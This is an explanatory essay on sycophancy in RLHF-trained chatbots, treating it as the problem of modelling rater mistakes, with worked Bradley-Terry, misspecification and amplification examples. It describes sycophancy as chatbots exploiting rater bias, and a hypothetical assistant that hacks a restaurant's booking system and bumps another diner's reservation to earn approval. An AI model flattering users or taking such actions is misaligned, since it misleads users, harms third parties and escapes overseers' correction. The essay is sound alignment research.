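# Sycophancy and rater error as the problem of modelling human mistakes

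## Learning from human judgments and the 2018 objection

A user tells a chatbot that antibiotics will shorten her cold and asks for help wording a request to her doctor. The chatbot compliments her on acting early and drafts the request, though antibiotics have no effect on the viruses that cause colds. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means affirming a user's belief, work or conduct because it is the user's, even when it is false or unwise. Flattering a weak business plan also counts, as does taking the user's side in a quarrel after hearing only the user's account. Formal work often defines the term more narrowly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), for instance, defines it as the tendency to endorse a false belief that the user's prompt signals.

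Chatbots of this kind start out as base models, which are language models trained only to predict text. Developers then train them further on the judgments of raters, who may be paid annotators or ordinary users pressing a thumbs-up button. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). By 2023 it had become the main way to prepare large language models for release, according to Casper, Davies and colleagues' survey of its flaws, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

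An argument older than these chatbots gives a general reason to expect trouble from such training. It concerns value learning, which means inferring what people want from their behaviour or judgments so that a machine can pursue it. According to the argument, a machine can only do better than the people it learns from if it has a correct model of their mistakes, and nobody has such a model.

### How the training works

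*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave RLHF its standard form, at first for simulated robots and Atari video games. A contractor watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. One neural network learned to assign scores that fitted these choices, and another, the policy, learned to earn high scores. Most of the original tasks needed between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time. The method was appealing because it could teach behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate. Nobody can steer a many-jointed simulated robot through a backflip by hand, and it is hard to write a formula for a good backflip, but anyone can say which of two attempts looks more like one.

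Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to a broad range of requests in language. Their team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the team trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several model responses to the same prompt. From rankings on about 33,000 prompts the team trained a reward model, which predicts how highly people will rate a response.
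3. The team trained the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, on about 31,000 further prompts.

The third set of prompts had no human labels. The policy is trained on these prompts using only the reward model's scores, so it has no other source to correct the reward model's errors about people.

The resulting models, called InstructGPT, were a clear improvement in the raters' judgment and on some other measures. Raters preferred the largest one to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. On tasks where the response should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). Human judgments evidently carry a good deal of usable information about what people want, and any account of their defects has to be consistent with that.

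Researchers use the term optimization pressure for how hard the last step pushes towards high scores. Developers usually limit this pressure by penalising the policy for straying far from its starting point. They can also skip the last step and use best-of-N, drawing N responses and keeping the one with the highest score. A larger N means more pressure.

### A formula that contains a theory of mistakes

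Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score r and ties the scores to choices as follows:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A's score is higher by 1, it predicts that raters choose A about 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a gap of 2 and 98% for a gap of 4. Christiano and colleagues compared the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Only differences matter, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predictions. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until the predicted percentages fit the raters' choices.

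The formula becomes an error model, an assumption about how a person's choices depart from what the person wants, when developers take r for what the rater wants and train a policy to maximise it. Used only to predict choices, it involves no notion of error. Under the error model, a rater who picks B although A has the higher score has made a mistake, and the formula sets the rate of such mistakes at 27% when the scores differ by 1 and 2% when they differ by 4. Mistakes are therefore assumed to be random slips that grow rarer as the difference in quality widens. Developers who use the formula this way make that assumption even if they never write it down.

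Researchers who study human decisions call the same assumption Boltzmann rationality. Their version multiplies the gap by a number β, the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person picks the better option more reliably. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard practice treats β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback. A single number cannot represent a rater who is careful about grammar but careless about medicine.

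The formula implies that rater errors vanish when the gap between two clips is very large, but real people always misclick or lose attention now and then. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. With this change, a clip that would win 80% of comparisons under the original formula wins 77%, and no clip can win more than 95%. Because the better clip still wins most of the time, these errors add noise to the scores without reversing their order, and the noise averages out with more comparisons.

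By contrast, collecting more comparisons does not correct an error that most raters share. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a flattering wrong answer to a blunt correct one. The formula then gives the wrong answer a score about 0.4 higher, because that is the gap at which it predicts a 60% share. Ten times as many comparisons would only estimate the 0.4 more precisely.

The same noise term also covers honest disagreement. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% among annotators, or between annotators and researchers, and object that current techniques model differences between evaluators as noise. Some of that disagreement may come from people wanting different things rather than from anyone making a mistake.

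### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, had already set out the difficulty in his essay "The easy goal inference problem is still hard". He considered a plan for controlling AI by having it observe what users say and do, infer their preferences, and try to make the world better by those preferences. He thought the plan promising, in part because researchers could start building such systems at once. But it depends on being able to model a human as an imperfect rational agent and extract the values that agent is imperfectly pursuing.

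Christiano isolated this assumption by supposing that the learner has unlimited computing power and the complete human policy, a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is then to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He called this the easy version of the problem and held that it remained wide open.

The reason is that the table mixes wants and mistakes without labelling them. Suppose a person orders dessert most evenings and says most mornings that she wishes she had not. The table predicts both perfectly, but it does not show whether the evening order is a mistake or the morning regret is insincere. A second table of the same kind would not show this either.

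A perfectly accurate model of a person lets a machine do what that person would do, mistakes included. Improving the model's accuracy, the usual remedy in machine learning, therefore takes us to mimicry "and no farther", as Christiano remarked. Matching an expert is enough for some purposes, but many of the uses that people hope for require better decisions than any available expert makes, and control of the machine matters most in these cases. To improve on the expert, the machine must know which parts of the expert's behaviour to keep and which to drop. Only a model of the expert's errors can supply that knowledge, which is why Christiano called the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

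He gave several reasons to think a good model of human error would be hard to find. The error models then in use were very simple. Some assumed random noise in the learner's observations of the person, and others assumed that people choose at random with a bias towards better actions, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Actual decisions come from a complicated mix of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and there may be no good answer to what a "perfect" human would do. Describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is probably no easier than writing down a complete model of their behaviour. A machine also cannot learn the error model in the ordinary way, because models are ordinarily tested on how well they predict, and two models that predict equally well can disagree about which actions were mistakes.

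Christiano allowed an exception for narrow domains, where people behave almost rationally, a simple error model is roughly right, and the method works. He expected it to work for driving from one place to another and to fail for designing a city or running a company. Rating a chatbot's answers doesn't fit neatly into either group, because some questions have answers that any attentive rater can check, while others concern medicine, law or the rater's personal life.

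In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Dragan and two colleagues date the essay to 2015, two years before the main paper on RLHF. It is usually dated to 2018, and it reached a wider readership that autumn, when the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment, opened with a series of posts on value learning. The series editor, Rohin Shah, summarised the republished essay in *Alignment Newsletter #31* (5 November 2018). He also described a companion post by Stuart Armstrong, which states formally that many different pairings of values and mistakes produce exactly the same behaviour. The argument is called the 2018 objection here, after the year of republication.

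### Other ways to misread a person

The first part of the *Value Learning* series also reprinted "Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning", a post by Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans that is dated 2017 in the reference list of *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021). Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a numerical statement of a goal, from observed behaviour. Misspecification is a mismatch between a learning method's assumptions and the process that produced its data. Steinhardt and Evans identified several sources of misspecification, besides bias, in data that come from people.

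A learner can be wrong about which actions were available to a person. If it treats an impossible action as available, it may infer that the person dislikes that action. This matters less for RLHF, where the learner has the exact set of responses the rater chose from.

A learner can also be wrong about what the person knew. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, a learner that assumes full knowledge will infer that she likes walks. Someone might take a drug that does not work because she falsely believes it does, because she picked up the wrong pill, or because she wants its side effects, and each explanation suggests a different preference. Raters often lack relevant knowledge too. A rater who cannot tell that a summary misstates its source will score it as if it were accurate. Such a blind spot is something that matters to the rater but that she cannot see or check when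 judging.

Steinhardt and Evans use procrastination as their worked example of a bias. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and does it on the last. They ran two learners on her behaviour. The first assumed, as is typical in the field, that Alice chooses optimally apart from random noise. After she had put the work off for six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finally wrote it, the learner attributed the whole sequence to a high level of noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned roughly to where it had begun. The second learner allowed for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the present, as people commonly do, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring. Assuming random slips thus led the first learner to mistake a regular pattern for a preference, and then to dismiss everything as noise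 when the pattern broke.

Long-term plans cause a different problem. If a person spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100, a learner that concludes she enjoys boredom will predict her actions correctly 99% of the time. A learner that understood the goal might predict finer details better and so be more accurate in the end. Steinhardt and Evans thought this argument reasonable but not safe to rely on, noting that in language modelling, crude models of word sequences had predicted better than models with a built-in theory of grammar. Ratings are an extreme case of short-term evidence, because they record how an answer looked a few seconds after the rater read it, before the advice has had consequences.

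Shah remarked in his note on the post that some of these worries are practical and would disappear if we had the complete human policy. Christiano's objection would remain even then.

### The reading of sycophancy that follows

A little algebra shows how the objection carries over to RLHF. Write v for how good a response is by the rater's own standard, the judgment that the rater would endorse with full information and time to think. Write b for a consistent departure from that standard, such as extra credit for agreement. If raters choose according to v + b, then

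P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−((v_A + b_A) − (v_B + b_B))))

This has the form of the Bradley-Terry formula, with r = v + b. Suppose the blunt correct answer has v = 1 and b = 0, and the flattering wrong answer has v = 0.5 and b = 0.9. Their scores are 1.0 and 1.4, so about 60% of raters choose the wrong answer. The reward model fits these choices perfectly, so testing its accuracy on further ratings will not reveal a fault. The misspecification lies only in interpreting the scores as v, when they also include b.

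On this account, sycophancy arises because raters systematically err in favour of agreement and the error model has no term for that error, so the reward model treats agreement as something people value and training then optimizes for it. Each part of this account could be false while the others hold. Raters might favour flattery only slightly. Models might already flatter before any human rates them; Casper and colleagues noted in 2023 that base models are also sycophantic and that it was unclear how much RLHF causes it. A reward model can also go wrong with faultless ratings, if it rewards a feature that happened to accompany good answers. How far training enlarges a given error b depends on optimization pressure, which separate theorems address.

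RLHF differs from Christiano's setting in two ways. First, it learns from people's judgments of the machine's behaviour rather than from their own conduct, so it isn't limited to imitating them. A policy can write a better sonnet than any of its raters could, provided that they recognise it as better. It is limited instead by what raters approve of, and beyond that point it can gain only by exploiting their errors. Second, however, the hardest part of Christiano's problem is often absent. He doubted that there was a fact about what an error-free person would want, but there is little doubt in the antibiotics case, where the user wants to get well and is wrong about a matter of fact. Sycophancy about facts is thus an easier instance of the 2018 problem than the dessert example, and we learn more from failure there about RLHF's error model than about human values.

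Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who had by then joined Google DeepMind to work on AI safety, made the connection in a talk on 24 October 2024, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024). She listed ways to end up with a wrong reward, starting with human irrationality and limited observation. In one of her hypothetical cases, a user asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant breaks into the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation. The user sees a confirmed table and gives a thumbs-up, which they would withdraw if they knew what the assistant had done. In another, a person with an addiction rewards the response that feeds it, though she would rather be rid of the addiction. Dragan also mentioned raters who prefer what sounds convincing to what is true because they do not know the subject. She summarized these cases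 as "our feedback sucks", even before considering that people differ and that their wishes change.

Dragan distinguished this from another fault. A reward model may learn from a few well-liked emojis that emojis are good, and the policy then puts them everywhere. The raters made no mistake here; the reward model overgeneralized from what they liked. Her remedy is to keep the system uncertain about the reward instead of letting it settle on one estimate. This does not help when raters err in a consistent direction. If feedback is systematically biased, she said, "you'll infer very bad, wrong things anyways". Her claim is about what the reward model learns, and she added that a capable model may know quite well that people would object.

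Others have come close to reading sycophancy as the 2018 problem in practice, without stating it in full. Casper and colleagues, including Dragan, called the standard way of fitting a reward model to human values "a doubly-misspecified problem", because a reward function represents one person's values poorly and because a single function cannot represent a diverse society. They also observed that reward models learn human approval rather than human benefit. But their survey discusses sycophancy mainly under raters' harmful biases, which they classed as a tractable problem that better practice within RLHF could address, while they classed the modelling of human values as a fundamental one. Anyone who holds that sycophancy is the 2018 problem in practice has to explain why it is fundamental rather than tractable.

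The closest recent theory, *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), derives sycophancy from the combination of biased feedback and an agent with a misspecified model of human preferences, for example one that does not distinguish agreement from correctness. The paper counts an agent's model as misspecified only if no model available to the agent predicts the feedback exactly. In the algebra above, the prediction is exact and the learner still gets the wrong value. Christiano's learner can predict every reaction from its raters and still be unable to determine which ones to discount. *Epistemic Traps* therefore supports the general idea that wrong assumptions can make sycophancy stable, but it describes a different mechanism under a similar name.

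RLHF was never meant as a full theory of human values, so none of this refutes a promise its inventors made. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to "any broader notion of 'human values'". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) presented learning from feedback as a research direction with no guarantee of success. It stated two assumptions, that a system can learn users' intentions accurately enough and that judging an outcome is, for many tasks, easier than producing it. The objection republished in 2018 bears on the first assumption, and raters' blind spots on the second. Christiano, who wrote that objection before he helped build RLHF, described the method in 2023 as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on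 harder alignment problems, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, a forum post that accompanied the survey.

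## Why choices alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Suppose that developers collect comparisons for conversations in which the user believes something false. In each one, a rater chooses between a response that agrees with the user and a response that corrects her. Raters choose the agreeing response 70% of the time. Running the Bradley-Terry formula backwards turns this share into a gap between the two scores:

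r_agree − r_correct = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

In standard practice, developers take the 0.85 as the amount by which raters value agreement over correction. But the number could also be the sum of a real preference and a bias, and the two may point in opposite directions:

| Explanation | How much raters value agreement over correction | Bias towards agreement | Sum | Predicted share choosing agreement | Share without the bias |
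|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 70% | 70% |
| Bias | −0.50 | 1.35 | 0.85 | 70% | 38% |

If the raters are unbiased, a good assistant should agree with the user, but if the bias explanation is right, raters really prefer correction by 0.5 and it should correct her.

More comparisons of the same kind cannot show which of the two explanations is right. They give a more precise estimate of the sum, but every way of splitting the sum predicts the same choices. Someone who started out thinking the two explanations equally likely should still think so after a million comparisons. Infinitely many other splits fit just as well, such as a preference for correction of 3 combined with a bias of 3.85.

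### Any behaviour fits any set of values

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. Like Christiano, they give the learner the complete human policy, which it must split into a planner and a reward function.

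Armstrong and Mindermann showed that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because we can always define a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. For example, a rater might want only corrections and still pick the agreeing response 70% of the time out of habit. Without some assumption about the planner, behaviour does not rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann also used an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever a machine does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

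All learning from data faces a problem of this sort, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of points. The usual solution is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. They found that several absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

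- The person wants nothing, and her planner just issues the observed behaviour.
- The person wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and she always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what she does, and she always picks what she wants least.

Any explanation that fits a person's behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, and some implausible explanations add only a few lines of code to that minimum. A sensible explanation can also be reversed, in both what the person wants and how they plan, while staying about the same length. For example, someone who wants to be healthy and sometimes slips up becomes someone who wants to be ill and usually fails. We therefore cannot tell which of the two is right by preferring the simpler explanation.

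Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that a sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones. One of their arguments uses anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to influence judgments. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human bias would have to include the size of every such effect. The comparison of lengths also depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short. Even if the conjecture is false, the mirror-image explanation remains.

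In the 70% example, a preference for simpler explanations makes the problem worse. The explanation without bias needs one number and the one with bias needs two, so a learner with this preference will conclude that raters value agreement.

### How accurate an error model has to be

Developers make assumptions about raters, so it matters how accurate those assumptions have to be. If a nearly correct error model always led to nearly correct values, steadily improving models of people would be enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied whether this holds for people who demonstrate a task, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

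When people choose from a continuous range of actions, even an arbitrarily small error in the learner's model of their behaviour can lead it to infer a badly wrong reward function. For example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter determines whether she likes low numbers or high ones. The learner observes her pick 1 and infers that she likes high numbers. In fact she likes low ones but greatly overrates a tiny band of numbers around 1. Because the band is so narrow, her behaviour as a whole hardly differs from what the model predicts.

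Hong and colleagues thought such cases unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to occur exactly where the learner happens to look. They also proved that, under a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the discrepancy between the assumed model and the person's real behaviour. A better human model then guarantees a tighter limit on the error. Roughly, the condition requires that as the reward for something rises, an option that has started to lose appeal never regains it. For example, making chocolate better should never lead someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla. The condition can fail even in simple settings. In one three-by-three grid they described, moving up is the best choice when the reward parameter is low or high, but not when it is in between.

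Their experiments supported the optimistic view. In three small grid mazes, the learner had to infer the value of a goal from simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about later rewards. In the video game Lunar Lander, it had to infer the position of the landing pad. Small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers then collected games from ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these players and gave the learner a series of human models, ranging from a near-perfect player to the imitation. The inferred position became more accurate as the model came closer to the real players. This is the best evidence that imperfect models can be good enough, but in each task the learner had to infer only a single number.

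The guarantee is little help with the 70% example. The Bradley-Terry formula meets the smoothness condition as long as scores stay within a fixed range. But if the bias explanation is true, a model that leaves out the bias predicts that 38% of raters will choose agreement, when 70% do. That error is large, so the theorem allows a large error in the reward, and the actual reward error is 1.35. The guarantee also depends on the model's error at the true reward, which the developers don't know. Hong and colleagues could measure that error only because they knew where the landing pad was.

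Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard models can tolerate. Their lenient standard requires the inferred reward to recommend the same best behaviour as the true reward. Their strict standard also requires it to rank all other ways of behaving in the same order. A learner that assumes people always act optimally cannot tolerate any error under either standard. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality, the counterpart of the Bradley-Terry formula, meets the lenient standard whenever the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often.

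Their theorems concern people acting in an environment, but we can treat a single comparison as a case with only one step. The reward model then picks the right winner as long as raters choose the better response more often than not. If raters truly prefer correction by 0.5 and have a bias of 0.3 towards agreement, about 45% of them choose the agreeing response, but the correction still gets the higher score. A bias larger than 0.5 puts the wrong response ahead. Bradley-Terry can therefore still work under a mild bias towards agreement if developers only need to know which of two responses is better, although it will get the size of the gap wrong.

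Under the strict standard, the only error the Boltzmann model allows for is a wrong value of the rationality parameter β. Developers who assume too much or too little noise will still rank everything correctly, as long as a single β describes the person. However, no value of β can correct for a consistent bias.

Both standards count a tiny difference between two rewards as a complete failure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced them with a distance that runs from 0, where two reward functions rank all behaviour identically, to 1. A distance of 0.5 means they have almost nothing in common. If the learner is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts future rewards, or about what the person's actions lead to, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can be about 0.5.

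They also proved that, for a very broad class of models, arbitrarily small changes in observed behaviour can produce large errors. For example, someone who prefers A to B by 0.01 picks A 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time, so a change of half a percentage point reverses the inferred preference. The person here hardly cares which option she gets, so the mistake does her little harm. The theorem shows that large errors are possible, but not how often they matter.

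Skalse and Abate criticised Hong and colleagues for measuring the error by the distance between reward parameters, since two reward functions can have close parameters and still rank everything in opposite order. They also objected that the data usually fit many reward functions equally well, and that Hong and colleagues had not established how often the smoothness condition holds. Skalse and Abate's own results cover the worst case over all reward functions. They acknowledged that a learner might avoid some of these failures by considering a narrower set of reward functions, though the set would still have to include the true one. The two groups' findings are compatible. Small modelling errors did little damage in a few simple tasks, but nothing guarantees this elsewhere, and a consistent bias strong enough to move most raters to the wrong answer is not a small error.

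### Learning the biases from data

An alternative is to learn the error model instead of assuming one. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated people in random mazes, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One type of simulated person planned perfectly. The others were short-sighted, gave too much weight to the present (with or without anticipating their own temptation), or were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type also had a version with random noise, making twelve in all. A neural network learned how these people planned from 8,000 examples of behaviour, and the researchers then used it to infer what the simulated people wanted.

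Because of the impossibility theorem, Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar mazes. In one version of the method, the learner also knew the true rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 examples. In another, it knew no rewards but assumed that people are close to optimal, which the researchers built in by first training the network to imitate a perfect planner. They scored each method by how much of the available reward a machine would earn if it acted on the inferred rewards:

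| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learn the biases, with rewards known in some mazes | 89.5% |
| Learn the biases, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Assume optimal behaviour | 67.0% |
| Learn the biases and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. Without the near-optimal starting point (bottom row), the method predicted people's actions in new mazes better than the others did. For the perfect planner, for example, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the same method with the starting point. But it earned almost nothing, which means it was close to useless for finding out what people wanted.

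Shah and colleagues were cautious about their positive results too. The neural network was only an approximate planner, and this lost more reward than the method gained by adapting to biases. For people who plan perfectly, an exact planner recovered 98% of the reward, compared with about 87% for the learned ones. But the exact planner did that well only when its assumptions were right, and it averaged just 72% over all twelve types. The study also involved no real people. The method assumes that someone has the same biases across tasks, which the researchers acknowledged is a strong assumption because people may use different rules of thumb in different areas. For example, a rater who goes along with users on history questions may be much stricter about medicine.

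Mistakes can be useful if the error model is correct. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a person near a hole, with a different reward in each of two directions. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers, so anyone who knows she is an optimist can infer her preference. In the same way, a developer who knew that the bias in the 70% example was 1.35 could subtract it from 0.85 and recover the true preference of −0.5.

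### Evidence that could break the tie

People infer one another's goals all the time, and they often agree about them. If a friend gets on the wrong train, we conclude that she made a mistake, not that she wanted to get lost. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that we must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. Their result therefore rules out only inference that makes no such assumptions.

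All learning requires assumptions, but an assumption about which choices are mistakes can be wrong without ever producing a failed prediction, as the 70% example and the bottom row of the table show. The 2018 objection is therefore not trivial, and the assumption has to be checked against something other than more choices of the same kind.

Most of us would accept that people who ask factual questions generally want correct answers. If raters judge on the user's behalf, this assumption rules out the no-bias explanation of sycophancy about facts. It does not determine the size of the bias, which could be anything above 0.85.

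Questions with verifiable answers could help to measure the bias. Suppose developers delete the user's statement of her false belief and show raters the same two answers, and 62% now choose the correct one. The correct answer is then worth 0.5 more than the other on its own merits. Adding the user's belief moved the gap by 1.35 towards agreement, and this shift is the bias. This estimate assumes that the user's statement affects only the bias, but raters may also reasonably value tact towards someone who has stated a view. To apply the estimate to questions that nobody can check, developers would also need to assume, as Shah and colleagues do, that people make the same errors across similar tasks.

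Another possibility is to give raters more information. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet when only a very unlikely hand could beat hers. She may want to win the money, or she may suspect that her opponent Bob holds that hand and want to flatter him by letting him win. Her call fits either motive, but watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would show which one she has. Similarly, developers could give raters a reliable source on the disputed fact. If the share choosing agreement then fell from 70% to about 38%, this would be strong evidence for the bias explanation and would indicate that the bias came from ignorance. If it stayed at 70%, the raters might value agreement, or they might have a bias that information does not remove.

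Developers could also ask raters to reconsider. Second thoughts come close to direct evidence of what raters would endorse with full information and time to think, but they are also behaviour and can be biased. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with participants about the rational answer to a decision puzzle, and some participants changed their minds. Even the order of survey questions can change what people report about their values. A rater who withdraws a choice when a researcher questions it may simply be agreeing with the researcher.

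These methods help less when there is no fact to check, as in the dessert example. For factual questions, developers can get the evidence, but they have to collect it separately because an ordinary comparison record contains only a prompt, the responses and a choice.

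## How optimization magnifies a bias in the raters

In the example where 70% of raters choose the agreeing response, the reward model learns to score agreement 0.85 above correction, and developers then train a policy on that score. A policy that only imitated the raters' choices would agree with mistaken users about 70% of the time. But training on the score makes high-scoring responses more likely, and the more strongly developers optimize for it, the further the policy's rate of agreement can rise above 70%.

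In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia worked out when optimization magnifies a bias in the raters. They first calculated how optimizing a given reward changes the policy, then traced the reward back to the raters' choices.

### What training does to the policy

The paper starts from the usual form of RLHF, which penalizes moving away from the base policy. The base policy is the model as it stands when training against the reward model begins. It is usually not a base model, because developers have generally already trained it on demonstrations. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, divided by a number s. (The paper writes β for s, but β already stands for the rationality parameter here.) A larger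 s shrinks the penalty, so it means stronger optimization.

This problem has an exact solution. For each possible response y with reward r,

new probability of y = base probability of y × e^(s·r) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(s·r) over the base policy's responses and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training thus multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A response that the base policy never gives will still never appear, and two responses with the same reward keep their relative frequency.

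Suppose that the base policy agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time and corrects her 80% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, let all agreeing responses have one reward and all correcting responses another, 0.85 lower. At strength 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^0.85, or about 2.34. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.58, which is a probability of 37%. The same calculation for greater strengths, and for the reward that raters would have given without their bias (−0.5, if the bias explanation is right), gives the following rates of agreement:

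| Optimization strength | Trained on the learned reward (+0.85) | Trained on the true reward (−0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 37% | 13% |
| 3 | 76% | 5% |
| 5 | 95% | 2% |

At strength 3, the same method turns the same base policy into a model that agrees with 76% of mistaken users if the reward contains the raters' bias, and with 5% if it doesn't. With the biased reward, an evenly split base policy would reach 70% agreement at strength 1, matching the raters' share, and would pass it at any greater strength. Under this simplification, any positive gap takes agreement towards 100% if the strength is high enough. Only the product of strength and gap matters, so a strength of 3 can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the reward model's scores.

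The paper's first theorem covers any feature of a response, and the rewards can vary freely. If g is 1 for responses that agree and 0 for the rest, then

rate of agreement after training − rate before = Cov(g, e^(s·r)) / Z

The covariance between g and the exponential weight is taken over the base policy's responses. It is positive, and training makes a behaviour more common, exactly when the responses that show the behaviour have larger weights on average than the rest. In the example, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (2.34 − 1) ≈ 0.21 and Z is about 1.27, so the rate rises by 17 percentage points, from 20% to 37%.

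The factor 0.2 × 0.8 measures how undecided the base policy is. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base policy that is sure of its answer, whatever the user thinks, effectively eliminates the amplification, because the factor is then close to zero. This conclusion holds less well as optimization gets stronger. At a given strength, training multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor wherever they start, so a base policy that agrees 1% of the time would agree 2% of the time at strength 1, but 11% at strength 3 and 41% at strength 5.

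### Average rewards and rare responses

The condition is simpler when the strength s is small. In that case e^(s·r) is close to 1 + s·r, so the covariance with the exponential weight reduces to a covariance with the reward itself. For a feature that a response either has or lacks, we only need the mean reward gap, which is the mean reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. By the second theorem, if the covariance with the reward is positive on average over prompts, sycophancy rises at every strength below some threshold. In the example, the approximation predicts a rise of 13.6 points per unit of strength. It matches the exact answer of 21.4% at strength 0.1, and gives 34% at strength 1, where the exact answer is 37%.

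The theorem does not specify the threshold, and above it the averages can mislead. Suppose that every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 5%, the most charming ones, score 3. Agreeing responses then score 0.85 less than corrections on average. If the base policy again agrees 20% of the time, agreement falls to 15% at strength 1 but rises to 83% at strength 3. Nearly all of that 83% is charming responses, which made up 1% of the base policy's output. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which a few excellent corrections eventually beat uniformly decent flattery. When they plotted the scores for three sampled prompts, the distributions were skewed to differing degrees. The mean reward gap therefore shows which way training starts to move the policy but not necessarily where the policy ends up.

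The table assumes a single reward for each kind of answer. It still holds if the rewards in both groups scatter around their averages in the same bell curve, because the scatter multiplies both weights by the same amount and cancels. If agreeing responses vary more in quality than corrections do, strong optimization pressure favours agreement more than the table suggests.

### Choosing the best of several responses

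The effect of best-of-N has an exact formula even in practice. Under the third theorem, each response has the weight N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher. With N = 16, a response in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.0005, one that beats 95% of the others has a weight of 7.4, and the best has a weight of 16. Best-of-N changes the rate of agreement by N times the covariance between agreement and U^(N−1), so the rate rises if agreeing responses are overrepresented near the top of the reward model's ranking.

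In the example, every agreeing response outscores every correction, so best-of-N returns an agreeing response unless all N draws are corrections. The probability of agreement is 1 − 0.8^N:

- 36% for N = 2
- 59% for N = 4
- 83% for N = 8
- 97% for N = 16

Under the true reward, best-of-N would return an agreeing response only if all N draws agreed, which happens 4% of the time for N = 2 and 0.2% for N = 4.

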